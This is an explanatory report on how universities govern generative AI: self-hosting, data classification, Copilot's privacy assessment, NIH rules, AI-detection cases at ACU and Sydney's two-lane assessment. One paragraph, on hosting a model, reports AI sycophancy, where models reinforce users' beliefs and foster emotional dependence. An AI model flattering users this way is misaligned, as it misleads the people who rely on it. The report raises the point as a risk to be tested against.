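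Per-user comparisons also become unreliable when a few people use agents heavily. One Erlangen user consumed almost five billion tokens in four weeks, more than 15% of the total. At the rental prices for gpt-oss-120b, those tokens would have cost between $500 and $2,000. A $20 seat would not have covered this use, because heavy users soon reach its limits.

### What a university gains and what it takes on

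Control over data is the best reason to self-host. Several Erlangen users described work they would not have sent to a vendor, such as searching internal notes and removing identifying details from medical records. Humanities researchers there analysed copyrighted texts. A contract can forbid a vendor to misuse such material, but the university has to trust the vendor to comply. A university that self-hosts must still assess the risks of its own service, and running a model locally does not alone make every use of personal data lawful.

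Local hosting does not rule out a breach either. In the 2024 design, an attacker who broke into the web interface could have read messages as they passed through, but not old conversations, because GWDG stored none. In 2025, Boehme presented plans to encrypt requests all the way to the model.

Self-hosting gives a university only partial independence. A vendor cannot withdraw a model that GWDG has already downloaded or raise its price, but GWDG still relies on other companies to develop new ones. None of its ten local chat models in November came from a European developer. GWDG warns that DeepSeek's models may give politically biased answers and censor topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government. Running the models locally does not remove any such bias, because it comes from their training, so it could still affect a political scientist's summary of sources on Taiwan.

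Bringing the service in-house has also not given users any recourse for hallucinations such as false references. GWDG warns that answers may be "completely incorrect" and disclaims liability for them, much as OpenAI does in its contract with California State. The University of Giessen's *Terms of Use* make users responsible for checking the output.

Users of the local models can change some settings, but these offer limited protection against errors. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, makes answers more predictable but not more accurate. Web search and uploaded documents help more, but they do not rule out errors. One of the sample instructions in GWDG's *Chat AI* asks the model for "citations to at least 3 research papers" with each answer. Without web search, this makes invented citations likely, like those the models produced in the biomedical reference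 test. GWDG would do better to recommend that users switch on web search for such requests and open every paper.

A university that hosts a model also takes on its sycophancy. Kunkel's list of AI's dangers includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the way AI reinforces its users' beliefs. A university can instruct a local model to challenge the user, but it would have to test whether that works and retest whenever it changes the model. That is a lot of testing for a team of five when eight models arrive at once, as they did in February.

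Whoever runs the model also becomes responsible for filtering harmful content. Microsoft's models return the results of a content filter with their answers. For local models, the computing centre has to decide whether it wants a filter and, if so, choose and maintain one. The centre's privacy promise leaves it no conversations to review, which makes misuse harder to investigate. NHR@FAU likewise does not log requests and says it has "no insight" into how people use its service. GWDG can spot an account that sends unusually many requests, but it can't spot a single dangerous request. For most universities, privacy is probably worth this loss of oversight, but they should make that choice deliberately.

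Open-weight models also remain some months behind the best closed ones. GWDG describes GLM 5.3 Flash, one of its strongest local models, as approaching Claude Opus 4.8 on coding and agent tasks. GWDG's *Commercial Models* already offers the newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6. The gap matters little for summarising a seminar text, but more for long programming tasks. The Erlangen user who had consumed five billion tokens eventually went back to commercial agents "because they are simply better", so the university no longer controls what that user gives them.

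## Protecting research and student data

Many universities that use commercial models classify their data to decide what may be entered into the models. Columbia University in New York has four classes. *Data Privacy and Security for AI Platforms* (Ames, 2026) gives examples of each: published research is public, a memo is internal, student records and unreleased research data are confidential, and health information and Social Security numbers are sensitive. Columbia's medical centre has its own table of tools.

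| Tool | Sensitive | Confidential or internal | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT or Gemini account | No | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT desktop app, chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT desktop app, Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT desktop app, Work agent | No | No | Yes |

*Data that Columbia's medical centre allows in six of the tools it lists.*

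Columbia University Irving Medical Center approves particular editions of a product, so users can't tell from the brand name alone whether a tool is approved. *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* prohibits putting patient data into the Workspace edition of Gemini but allows it in an Enterprise edition that the centre plans to offer. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users can apparently switch from an approved mode to an unapproved one without leaving the program. Vendors also add features through updates, sometimes before the centre's IT department has reviewed them.

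Student data can fall into two classes at once. Columbia normally classes education records as confidential, a class that would let a lecturer summarise course marks in Gemini. An extension request that mentions the student's depression also contains health information, so the stricter class applies.

### Where named patients' transcripts may go

Suppose a researcher has 40 interview transcripts in which patients give their names and describe their treatment, and wants a model to sort the passages by theme. Columbia's medical centre treats these transcripts as sensitive research health information. The researcher may use ChatGPT Education to process them, but only with permission from the ethics board that reviews research on people and a second internal approval. If the study's ethics application didn't mention AI, the researcher would probably have to amend it.

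A patient who mentions a rare disease and a small town may be easy to identify even after the researcher deletes the names from the transcripts. Columbia University's *Data Classification* (2026) lists unpublished research data as only confidential, but the researcher should treat the transcripts as sensitive until the ethics board agrees that they no longer identify anyone.

UC has four data protection levels, from P1 for public information to P4. UCOP's *Classification of Information and IT Resources* reserves P4 for data whose disclosure could bring significant fines or seriously harm patients or research subjects, among others. The transcripts almost certainly belong in P4. Whether a UC researcher may put them into ChatGPT depends on the campus.

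The UC Davis terms of use allow OpenAI's services to process data only up to P2 and prohibit any confidential medical information. In *Open AI's ChatGPT Enterprise*, Bengfort (2026) told the UC San Francisco campus that its version covers P3 and P4 data and complies with US health privacy law. The UC Office of the President (UCOP) says its staff may use P4 data if their manager approves a formal request that also goes to the privacy office.

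| Institution | Tool | May the transcripts go in? |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's medical centre | ChatGPT Education | Yes, with ethics board and internal approval |
| UC San Francisco | ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, as far as the data level is concerned |
| UC Office of the President | ChatGPT Edu | Only after a formal request |
| UC Davis, main campus | ChatGPT Edu | No |
| University of Southern California | ChatGPT Edu | No |

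*The same transcripts at five institutions that have contracts with OpenAI.*

Rules can differ between UC campuses because each campus issues its own terms of use, based on a template from the 2024 agreement. They may also vary within UC Davis, which applies different terms to staff of its health system. It is unclear whether the agreement that began on 1 December 2026 changes the P2 limit. That agreement excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, so it may not cover campus researchers' use of patient data.

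The University of Southern California (USC), a private university, is stricter than any of these. USC's *Faculty Guidance* warns against sharing personal information, health information or protected student records with any AI tool, even though USC's contract with OpenAI prohibits training on users' prompts. At the time, USC was preparing a separate workspace for its hospital staff.

### SURF assesses Microsoft 365 Copilot

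In Europe, a university may also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It describes which personal data a system will process and why, evaluates whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to the people concerned, and sets out measures to reduce those risks. The people concerned include those who never use the tool, such as a student whose name appears in a lecturer's email.

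Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template for a data protection impact assessment, but Microsoft stresses that its customers remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements. A vendor's template saves work, though a university that relies on one lets the vendor frame the questions.

Dutch universities can instead use the work of SURF, their IT cooperative, which arranges independent assessments of widely used products, publishes them and negotiates with the vendors over the results. The universities still make the final decision. SURF's *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* compares the ten employees of its vendor compliance team with Microsoft's 221,000. SURF worked on Copilot with SLM, the justice ministry's office for managing large suppliers, which gave the team some bargaining power.

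Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid assistant inside Word, Outlook and other Office programs. It can draw on the files and emails that a university stores with Microsoft, so a lecturer could ask it to summarise everything about one student. The assessment did not cover the ordinary Copilot chatbot. Staff at Eindhoven University of Technology could keep using the chatbot while 50 employees tested the paid product in a pilot with twenty other institutions, according to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*.

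In December 2024, SURF and SLM published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot that rated four risks as high. Microsoft did not make clear which personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot. When users asked to see that data, Microsoft's answers were incomplete and hard to understand. Copilot was also likely to generate wrong or incomplete personal data, and users who trusted it too much would not notice (Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisicos* reproduced these findings). The fourth risk was how long Microsoft kept diagnostic records, which identify users by a pseudonym.

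Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a risk rated high must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. SURF advised its members not to use the product for the time being and continued to negotiate.

| Risk | December 2024 | Since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what Microsoft records about users | High | Low |
| Poor answers to users who ask for their data | High | Low |
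| Wrong or incomplete personal data in answers | High | Medium |
| Long retention of diagnostic records | High | Medium |

*SURF's ratings of the four risks that it first considered high.*

SURF lowered the ratings on 11 September 2025, after Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four risks. The two risks that fell to low are ones a company can fix by disclosing more. Microsoft has also set a general 18-month limit on keeping diagnostic records, which the assessors still consider too long.

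The new advice was to use Copilot with restraint. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, explained in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) that universities could consider limited use after taking many precautions. They had to write clear AI policies, choose privacy-friendly settings, block Copilot's access to the search engine Bing and monitor the quality of work done with it. The nine low risks were low only for universities that followed the recommendations. SURF also warned that it might again rate the two medium risks as high if Microsoft did too little.

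Kimmijser (2026), who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, reported on 27 May in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the next review left the recommendation unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser presented this as confirmation that responsible use "continues to be possible", which is a generous description because the recommendation is to use Copilot sparingly.

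### When a wrong answer breaks data protection law

Language models generate false information about people as well as false references. This creates a risk under the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or delete false data. The risk has proved hard to remove because it comes from the model.

A head of department might ask Copilot to summarise emails about a doctoral candidate and receive a summary wrongly listing two progress reviews as missed when the supervisor had postponed them. The university would then hold a false statement about an identifiable person and might act on it, even though nobody had leaked anything and no vendor had trained a model on the emails. The candidate has a right to have the statement corrected but will probably never learn that it exists.

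According to Kimmijser, Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so users must review what it produces. SURF's first assessment had already warned that this may fail because people rely on the tool too much to notice its errors. SURF has the better argument, since telling busy staff to be careful is not enough to show that a university took reasonable steps against false data.

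Microsoft has added a filter meant to stop Copilot from evaluating employees based on their workplace messages. This should prevent some harmful answers, but filters can also make answers incomplete, which is part of the same risk. For example, a summary of a bullying complaint would mislead readers if it left out the accusation. In the 2025 assessment, universities could not switch off or adjust the filters.

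SURF asked universities to pass on every complaint about inaccurate personal data or wrong filtering. SURF could use these complaints as evidence in its negotiations, though they will miss errors that nobody notices. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can at least make accuracy a condition of using a tool, whereas California State's contract with OpenAI does not.

### Research funders' rules

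A research funder can forbid uses of generative AI that a university's own table allows. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. Applications contain unpublished ideas and early results, and reviewers promise to keep them confidential. NIH reasoned that reviewers who paste an application into an online tool cannot know where the text goes, who sees it or what happens to it later.

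The prohibition applies regardless of the university's contract. A reviewer at Columbia could not use ChatGPT Education to review an application, even though Columbia allows unpublished research data there. The wording of the ban also covers a model on the reviewer's own computer, although that would keep the application private.

NIH's rules on genomic data extend to the models researchers build. Some of the data in NIH's repositories is under controlled access, which means only researchers NIH has approved for a specific project may use it. They may not share it with anyone not named in their approved request.

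NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) confirms that entering such data into a public generative AI tool breaks this rule. NIH gives a third-party tool as its example of a public tool, and OpenAI is still a third party when a university pays for the licence. Researchers with approved access should therefore not assume that a tool is acceptable just because their university has cleared it for sensitive data.

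NIH also treats a generative model trained on controlled data as a derivative of that data, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone who obtains the model's parameters may be able to extract that data. Researchers may still develop such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete the model when the project closes, unless they renew the project.

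This restriction hinders science. A laboratory that trains a model to generate artificial genomes cannot publish the model with its paper. Other scientists can test the model only with NIH's approval and in collaboration with the laboratory. Self-hosting does not avoid the restriction, which applies wherever the model runs.

NIH described these March 2025 restrictions as temporary, and they apply until it issues the further guidance on models that it promised. In May 2025, it asked researchers how to prevent leaks from models without blocking useful work (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). That December, it proposed revising its genomic rules and adopting a common policy for all controlled-access data from human participants.

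### What a promise not to train leaves open

The university contracts with OpenAI in these cases all restrict training on users' data. This protects against a passage from an unpublished paper being used to train a future model and reappearing in a stranger's chat. OpenAI still receives and processes the text.

An AI provider may also store the data that users enter. Departments in the University of California Office of the President (UCOP) can connect their own software directly to OpenAI's models. UCOP's *OpenAI API* notes that OpenAI may keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to provide the service and detect abuse. UCOP also offers a version with zero data retention for work that needs it. California State's contract lets OpenAI keep personal data for as long as the agreement runs, whereas Göttingen's Chat AI keeps conversations with its local models in the user's browser.

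Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that autumn. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, but another court's order could. OpenAI's business terms allow it to use customers' content where the law requires it, even if training on that content is banned.

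Connected drives raise a different problem because users no longer choose each piece of text they send. UCOP lets staff link ChatGPT to Box, its cloud file service, so a chat can draw on any file the user has permission to open. Someone who would never paste patient transcripts into a chat might still connect the folder that contains them. Copilot has similar access to internal documents at Eindhoven, so its answer to one employee could include marks from a spreadsheet that a colleague saved in an open folder.

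Southern Methodist University in Texas tells its members to treat each connection to an AI platform separately. According to the university's *Using AI Tools with University Data*, approval of a platform does not extend to its plugins, agents and connectors, which may send data to companies that have not necessarily signed an agreement with the university.

A contract clause also doesn't cover personal accounts. UC Riverside's *ChatGPT security guidance* (2023), issued before UC had any agreement with OpenAI, told staff and students that using ChatGPT counted as personal use and that they were individually responsible for complying with OpenAI's terms. Someone who logs in with a private email address today is in much the same position. Ames warns that most leading developers train on consumers' chats by default, that deleted chats may remain on their servers, and that contractors sometimes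 read conversations to improve the models.

### A professor loses two years of work

In a January 2026 *Nature* column, Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, described losing two years of work that he had kept in ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT* reported that he had a paid personal account, ChatGPT Plus. He used it to structure grant applications, revise publications and prepare lectures and exams.

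In August 2025 Bucher turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option to see whether he could still use all of its functions without giving OpenAI his data. His chats disappeared and his project folders were empty. Briefly's *When two years of academic work vanished with a single click* quotes him as writing that there had been no warning and no way to undo the change. OpenAI's support first replied through an AI agent, and a human employee eventually told him that the company could not recover the data.

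Some readers were unsympathetic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* pointed out that ChatGPT has a backup function, which Bucher apparently had not used. Downes, who writes about learning technology, urged people to always keep a copy on another machine. This is good advice, but Bucher had also expected a warning and a recovery period, and it is reasonable to expect both from software that people pay to use for work.

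Rules that limit who may see data would not have prevented this loss. UC at least has a second scale, for availability, which rates how badly losing a system or its data would affect the university. Bucher's chats would probably rank low on it, because a campus can function without one professor's drafts. Universities would have to tell staff explicitly not to keep the only copy of anything in a chatbot. Short retention makes backups more important, since a vendor cannot restore data it has already deleted.

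Bucher had also used the account to analyse students' exam answers, according to dev.ua's *Professor lost two years of "carefully structured academic work" in ChatGPT*. If the answers identified the students, analysing them there may have been a more serious problem for the university than the lost drafts. The GDPR requires a contract between a university and a supplier that processes personal data for it, and a professor's private subscription does not normally include one.

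### Do strict rules push people to personal accounts?

A strict rule could expose more data than a lenient one if it leads people to use personal AI accounts. Someone at USC with 40 patient transcripts could sort them by hand for several weeks, give up on the analysis, or paste them into a personal account that evening. The last option is the worst for the patients and the one the university is least likely to discover.

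Banning a licensed AI tool for some data can increase the risk of exposure if people switch to personal accounts. Suppose that everyone who wants to use AI on the data would use the licensed tool if the university allowed it, and that a personal account is ten times as likely to expose the data. A ban then increases the risk if more than a tenth of those people switch. In this simple model, a ban increases the risk whenever the share who switch is larger than the risk of the licensed tool divided by the risk of a personal account.

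The model leaves out some reasons for strict rules. A lenient rule may attract people who would otherwise have done the work by hand, which would put more data at risk. A lenient rule also makes the university responsible for the consequences. In addition, patients who agreed to an interview did not necessarily agree to have a company process it.

People who sell or buy AI tools often argue for leniency. Kimmijser warns of the security risks of uncontrolled "bring your own AI" and recommends a validated product, of the kind Microsoft offers. The Daily Bruin reported that UC defended its OpenAI deal on similar grounds.

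There is good evidence that people use unapproved tools, but little evidence that strict rules cause this. Many employees in the EDUCAUSE survey used outside AI tools, though few said their institution offered no tools they wanted. Most California State students who used ChatGPT kept to the free version. Habit and convenience seem to matter a good deal, and relaxing the data rules would not change either.

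UC San Francisco's experience slightly supports the opposing view. Its Versa Chat, which accepted patient data, had more than 9,000 users by February 2026, so people do adopt an approved tool that fits their work. Bengfort does not say how many of these users would otherwise have used personal accounts. A better test would be to survey researchers at UC Davis and UC San Francisco about their use of personal accounts, because one campus forbids patient data in ChatGPT and the other allows it.

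The case against data restrictions is strongest when they leave people no approved way to do legitimate work. Columbia's medical centre forbids patient data in many tools but allows it in several others, so a researcher there has less reason to break the rule. The UC president's office requires a formal request and a manager's approval, which is inconvenient but much quicker than sorting 40 transcripts by hand.

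## Student coursework: detection at one Australian university, supervised assessment at another

Some universities try to detect AI-written text in students' work. Others allow AI in unsupervised work and use supervised tasks to check what students have learned. Australian Catholic University (ACU) relied partly on detection software until March 2025. The University of Sydney never gave its lecturers detection software, and since the second half of 2025 it has not let them ban AI in unsupervised work.

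### Thousands of referrals at Australian Catholic University

ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. These figures come from internal documents seen by ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, and appear in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor at ACU, called the figures "substantially overstated". Broadley acknowledged that referrals had increased but would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

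According to Broadley, ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. This is hard to reconcile with the internal documents. If 90% of 6,000 cases concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. Even if ACU confirmed all 600, and they were half of the total, it would have confirmed only about 1,200 breaches. Dismissing a quarter of the 6,000 cases would leave about 4,500. Either the documents overstate the AI cases, as Broadley suggests, or many cases ended in some other way. Some may still have been open, and ACU also lets lecturers settle minor cases as "poor academic practice".

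The dismissal rate doesn't measure how many of the accused students were innocent. A university may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof, and an innocent student may accept a finding of misconduct to end the process.

Many of the AI cases involved the AI detector that Turnitin introduced in 2023. It estimates what percentage of a text AI wrote and highlights the suspect passages. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, the staff guidance at Australian Catholic University (ACU), allowed staff to use the score as an initial flag but required other evidence before they referred a student. Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone.

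Emails and documents obtained by ABC News indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The report on one paramedic student's essay labelled 84% of it as AI-written. When the student asked for more evidence, ACU sent the same essay without the report's highlighting. ACU may have dismissed such cases as soon as an investigator opened the file, but that would not have helped a student who had already waited months for an investigator to open theirs.

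Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate job. ACU told another student that ten weeks was well within the time it was allowed, and cited the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. Its integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended. Broadley conceded that investigations had sometimes been too slow and said ACU regretted the effect on some students.

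Little systematic research examines how accusations affect students. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of students who had been through a formal investigation. The result is tentative because the researchers found only 22 such students among 771 participants. It also covers all kinds of misconduct.

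Australian Catholic University (ACU) switched off Turnitin's AI detector on 17 March 2025. Its *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) presented the change to staff as a pilot. According to ABC News, ACU had found the tool ineffective, and its internal documents show it had known of problems for more than a year. Lecturers could still refer students on other grounds, and complaints continued. In September, a student posted that ACU had apparently accused them of using AI to create someone's heart rate.

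### What a detector's score proves

Suppose students hand in 20,000 essays and AI wrote 5% of them, or 1,000. A detector that catches 80% of these flags 800 and misses 200. If it also flags 5% of the 19,000 human-written essays, it adds 950 false flags. Only 800 of the 1,750 flagged essays (46%) are AI-written, so a flagged student is more likely to be honest than not.

If the detector flags only 1% of honest essays, there are 190 false flags, and 81% of flagged essays are machine-written. In general, let p be the share of essays that are machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest essays that it flags. The share of flagged essays that are machine-written is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

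| Machine-written essays | False-flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged essays that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 800 | 950 | 46% |
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 20% | 5% | 3,200 | 800 | 80% |
| 20% | 1% | 3,200 | 160 | 95% |

*Results for 20,000 essays and a detector that catches 80% of the machine-written ones.*

The probability that an essay with a given score was written by AI therefore depends on how many students in the course let AI write their essays. Universities don't know this number, which is why they wanted detectors. Surveys give only a rough idea, because the 12% of UK undergraduates who said they put AI text straight into assessed work may not have done so in every essay.

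Australian universities typically decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so a breach must be more likely than not. A flag alone would not meet this standard in the first row of the table. It would in the second row, but a university that relied on it would still punish 190 honest students. A low false-flag rate therefore does not make it fair to use the score as the only evidence.

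The false-flag rates in this example are assumptions. ACU told staff that Turnitin labels text as AI-written "with 98 per cent confidence", but for the reason just given, this does not mean that 98% of flagged students used AI. ACU also warned that scores below 20% carried a higher risk of false positives. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier controlled tests in which detectors were inaccurate and unreliable, and often misclassified the work of people writing in a second language. Any measured rate also goes out of date quickly, because a detector may do better or worse on text from newer models.

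False flags probably also fall on some students much more than others. A student whose writing resembles a machine's may be flagged repeatedly while most classmates never are. If each honest essay instead had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who wrote 24 essays over a degree would have a 21% chance of at least one.

Human markers do not seem to be a good substitute. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) summarises several studies. In one by Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024), experienced teachers identified only 38% of AI-written texts and were overconfident. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to five take-home exams at a UK university. Markers missed 94% of them and, on average, graded them half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Those markers had not been told to expect AI submissions, but Kofinas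 and colleagues (2025) found that even when experienced markers were asked to look for AI writing, they could not reliably distinguish it from students' own work and sometimes marked down genuine work for being too perfect.

A second piece of evidence can add to the detector's score only if it is much more common in machine-written essays than in honest ones. ACU's list of signs included both fabricated references and an absence of typing errors. Suppose 90% of machine-written essays and 45% of honest ones have no typing errors. Of the 1,750 flagged essays, 46% are machine-written, and among those with no typing errors the share would rise only to 63%. If 30% of machine-written essays and 3% of honest ones contained fabricated references, the share among flagged essays with that sign would be 89%. Both calculations assume that the sign and the flag are independent, which may overstate how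 much the sign adds, since a detector and a suspicious marker may both react to the same smooth prose.

Lecturers can also check whether a journal published a cited article. Fabricated references may be a breach even if AI did not produce them.

Some Australian universities still use Turnitin's detector. The University of Melbourne keeps it as a flag and told its student magazine, Farrago, that a report alone is not enough to support an allegation. Students and tutors told the magazine that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often blurred, much as it was at ACU. The University of New England (UNE) switched the detector off on 18 February 2026, as Curtin had done the month before. UNE said it has no use for a detector because it no longer restricts AI in learning tasks and holds its other assessments in controlled environments.

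### Sydney separates learning from checking

The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two "lanes", secure and open. In secure assessments, staff supervise students in person and can ban, restrict or allow AI. In open assessments, students work unsupervised and may use AI if they acknowledge it.

| | Secure | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To check what students have learned | To help students learn |
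| Supervision | In person | None required |
| Can the lecturer ban AI? | Yes | No |
| Examples | Written and oral exams, in-class tests, observed placements | Essays, lab reports, online quizzes, honours theses |

*The two kinds of assessment at the University of Sydney.*

In its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, the University of Sydney argues for this division on the grounds that lecturers cannot reliably stop or detect AI use in unsupervised work. If they ban it anyway, students who obey the ban compete with students who ignore it, and the marks no longer show who has learned more. Sydney concludes that it should not make rules it can't enforce. It also rejects "traffic lights" that permit some uses of AI in an assignment but not others. It says lecturers should instead offer students a menu of uses and explain which ones help them learn.

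Students still have a reason to do the open work themselves, because they will later face supervised tasks on the same material. Danny Liu, who helped develop the approach, told ABC News that the university wanted to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating".

Students must name the AI tool and version they used and briefly describe how they used it. If a student doesn't acknowledge using AI, staff should assume they didn't use it. This assumption will often be wrong, given how many students use AI, but it means that students, unlike those at ACU, don't have to prove they didn't use it.

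Sydney had aimed by January 2025 to stop lecturers from banning AI in open assessments. The current rules took effect in the second semester of that year. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities, reported that Sydney was reclassifying about 25,000 assessments. Educational designers proposed a new category for each one, and the lecturer in charge confirmed it.

Redesigning degrees is harder than relabelling assessments. According to its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Sydney expects to take two or three years to put secure assessments in the right places across each degree, starting with the final year. Until then, a course may have many open assessments but no supervised task that tests the same skills.

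In August 2026, the University of Sydney set out the next stage in *Education in the age of AI*. Students would have to demonstrate key abilities before moving on to harder material, and again before graduating. Some of these tasks would be pass/fail, because they are meant to confirm that a student meets a standard rather than to rank students.

It is too early to tell whether this has worked. The University of Sydney's latest breach figures are from 2024, before the new rules. That year, 5% of students on taught courses were involved in reported breaches, but the university suspects that staff under-detected and under-reported misconduct. International students made up 49.8% of enrolments but 71.6% of reported breaches. That gap could reflect lecturers' suspicions as well as students' conduct, but it can't be due to detection software, which lecturers did not have.

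Later breach figures will not be a good test of the new system either. Acknowledged AI use in an essay used to be a breach if the lecturer had banned it. It no longer is, so reports could fall even if students learned nothing. Comparing the same students' marks in open and secure tasks over several years would be more informative. A widening gap would probably mean that students were relying on AI for things they couldn't do themselves.

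Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students that gives some reason to expect such a gap. Students given unguided access to AI did much better on practice problems but worse on an exam taken without it. This supports Sydney's decision not to treat open work as proof of learning. It also suggests that unrestricted AI use in open tasks may leave students less prepared for the secure ones.

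### Agents that do the whole assignment

Sydney developed its approach when students mostly copied text from a chatbot. An AI agent with access to a student's account could now open the course website, read the instructions and lecture slides, write an essay and upload it, without the student having to read any of it.

Online quizzes were already vulnerable. The University of Sydney's FAQ describes browser plugins that answer multiple-choice and short-answer questions in Canvas, its course platform, without detection. At the university's *Town Hall April 2025* (2025), staff saw demonstrations of AI completing quizzes, writing lab reports and helping a student during an online oral exam. The university's *TL;DR* also lists podcasts and videos that use the student's own face and voice among the tasks at risk.

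Sydney warns that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories, so asking for evidence of the writing process doesn't solve this problem. Requiring three drafts makes cheating slightly more work for a student who copies from a chatbot, but an AI agent can produce the drafts too.

Under Sydney's rules, a student whose AI agent wrote an entire essay has apparently committed no breach if the student acknowledges this accurately. The lecturer can give a bad essay a low mark, but if the essay is good, the university has to rely on a later secure task to reveal that the student hasn't learned the material.

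Whether supervised assessment works depends on how the marks are combined. Suppose open tasks count for 60% of a course and a final exam for 40%, and the pass mark is 50. If an AI agent earns 85% on the open tasks, the student has 51 points and passes without answering any exam questions. If the exam counts for 60% instead, the student has 34 points from the open tasks and needs only 27% in the exam.

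The university can close this gap by making the exam a hurdle, a task that students must pass whatever their other marks. Its FAQ suggests a hurdle at the end of each year as one model, and some disciplines have considered giving grades only for secure tasks. But the FAQ also suggests that lecturers may want to weight open tasks more heavily because students put more effort into them, which looks outdated now that an AI agent can do the work.

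Hurdles have to come early, because a student who leaves a year's coursework to an AI agent and then fails has lost a year and the fees for it. Sydney could identify such students sooner at the progression points it proposed in August, provided the tasks cover what the open work was supposed to teach.

### The price of supervision

Sydney acknowledges in its FAQ that secure assessment brings a high workload, which it says will grow as AI spreads to glasses, pins and hearing aids. In its August paper, the university nevertheless expects the reform to reduce workload. Both could be right, because each secure task takes more work but a degree would need fewer tasks. The reduction depends on departments dropping some of their existing assessments.

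The University of Sydney already supervised many assessments before the reform. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* reports about 1,900 exams with 220,000 sittings in 2024, and 460 tests during the semester with another 67,000 sittings. Students also made over 2.2 million submissions that year, too many for the university to supervise, which explains why it wants secure tasks only at selected points in a degree.

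Oral exams are particularly hard to scale. A 15-minute conversation with each of 500 students takes 125 hours, not counting the time needed to schedule the exams and agree on marks. The University of Queensland introduced its own secure assessment policy in 2026, and some courses held oral exams at night and at weekends, which annoyed many students. This comes from IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Guardian.

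The same article describes a rushed change at the Australian National University. Less than two weeks before the semester began, one lecturer's college issued new guidance encouraging in-person exams, with almost no training. Another staff member supported stricter exams but thought universities were acting in a panic. Will Bateman, a law professor there, argued for investing in secure exam equipment so that universities wouldn't have to send everyone back to handwritten exams.

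Disabled students may lose the most from a hasty return to exams. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that the AI tools universities now treat as a threat are part of how many disabled students learn. A student who has used AI all semester to organise their writing may suddenly have to work without it in the assessment that matters most. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that oral exams penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency rather than understanding.

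In *The off-ramp*, the newsletter writer themindfile thinks the division between open and secure tasks is itself the problem. Lecturers can make open tasks as flexible and inclusive as they like, but only secure tasks count as proof that a student deserves the degree, so the benefits of inclusive design would be confined to the work that matters less.

Sydney's rules allow adjustments. An examiner may permit AI in a secure task, so a student could use one approved tool under supervision. A secure task can also be a practical demonstration rather than a timed essay. For an oral exam, a department could mark only the content of the answers and give students who stammer more time or let them type. These options need staff and preparation, which the rushed changes at the Australian National University lacked. The objection is therefore stronger against hurried exams than against supervision in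 general.

Sydney's requirement for in-person supervision is harder for online students to meet. A student who lives 800 kilometres from campus would have to travel or find a local test centre. Future Campus' *New Assessment Framework measures learning* (2026) argues that well-controlled online assessments can leave a more transparent record than many physical ones, which would make a physical site unnecessary. Its author's organisation helps partners design such assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Software can lock down the student's own computer but has much less control over a second device outside the camera's view. Sydney's demonstration of AI assisting in an online oral exam also supports requiring in-person supervision.

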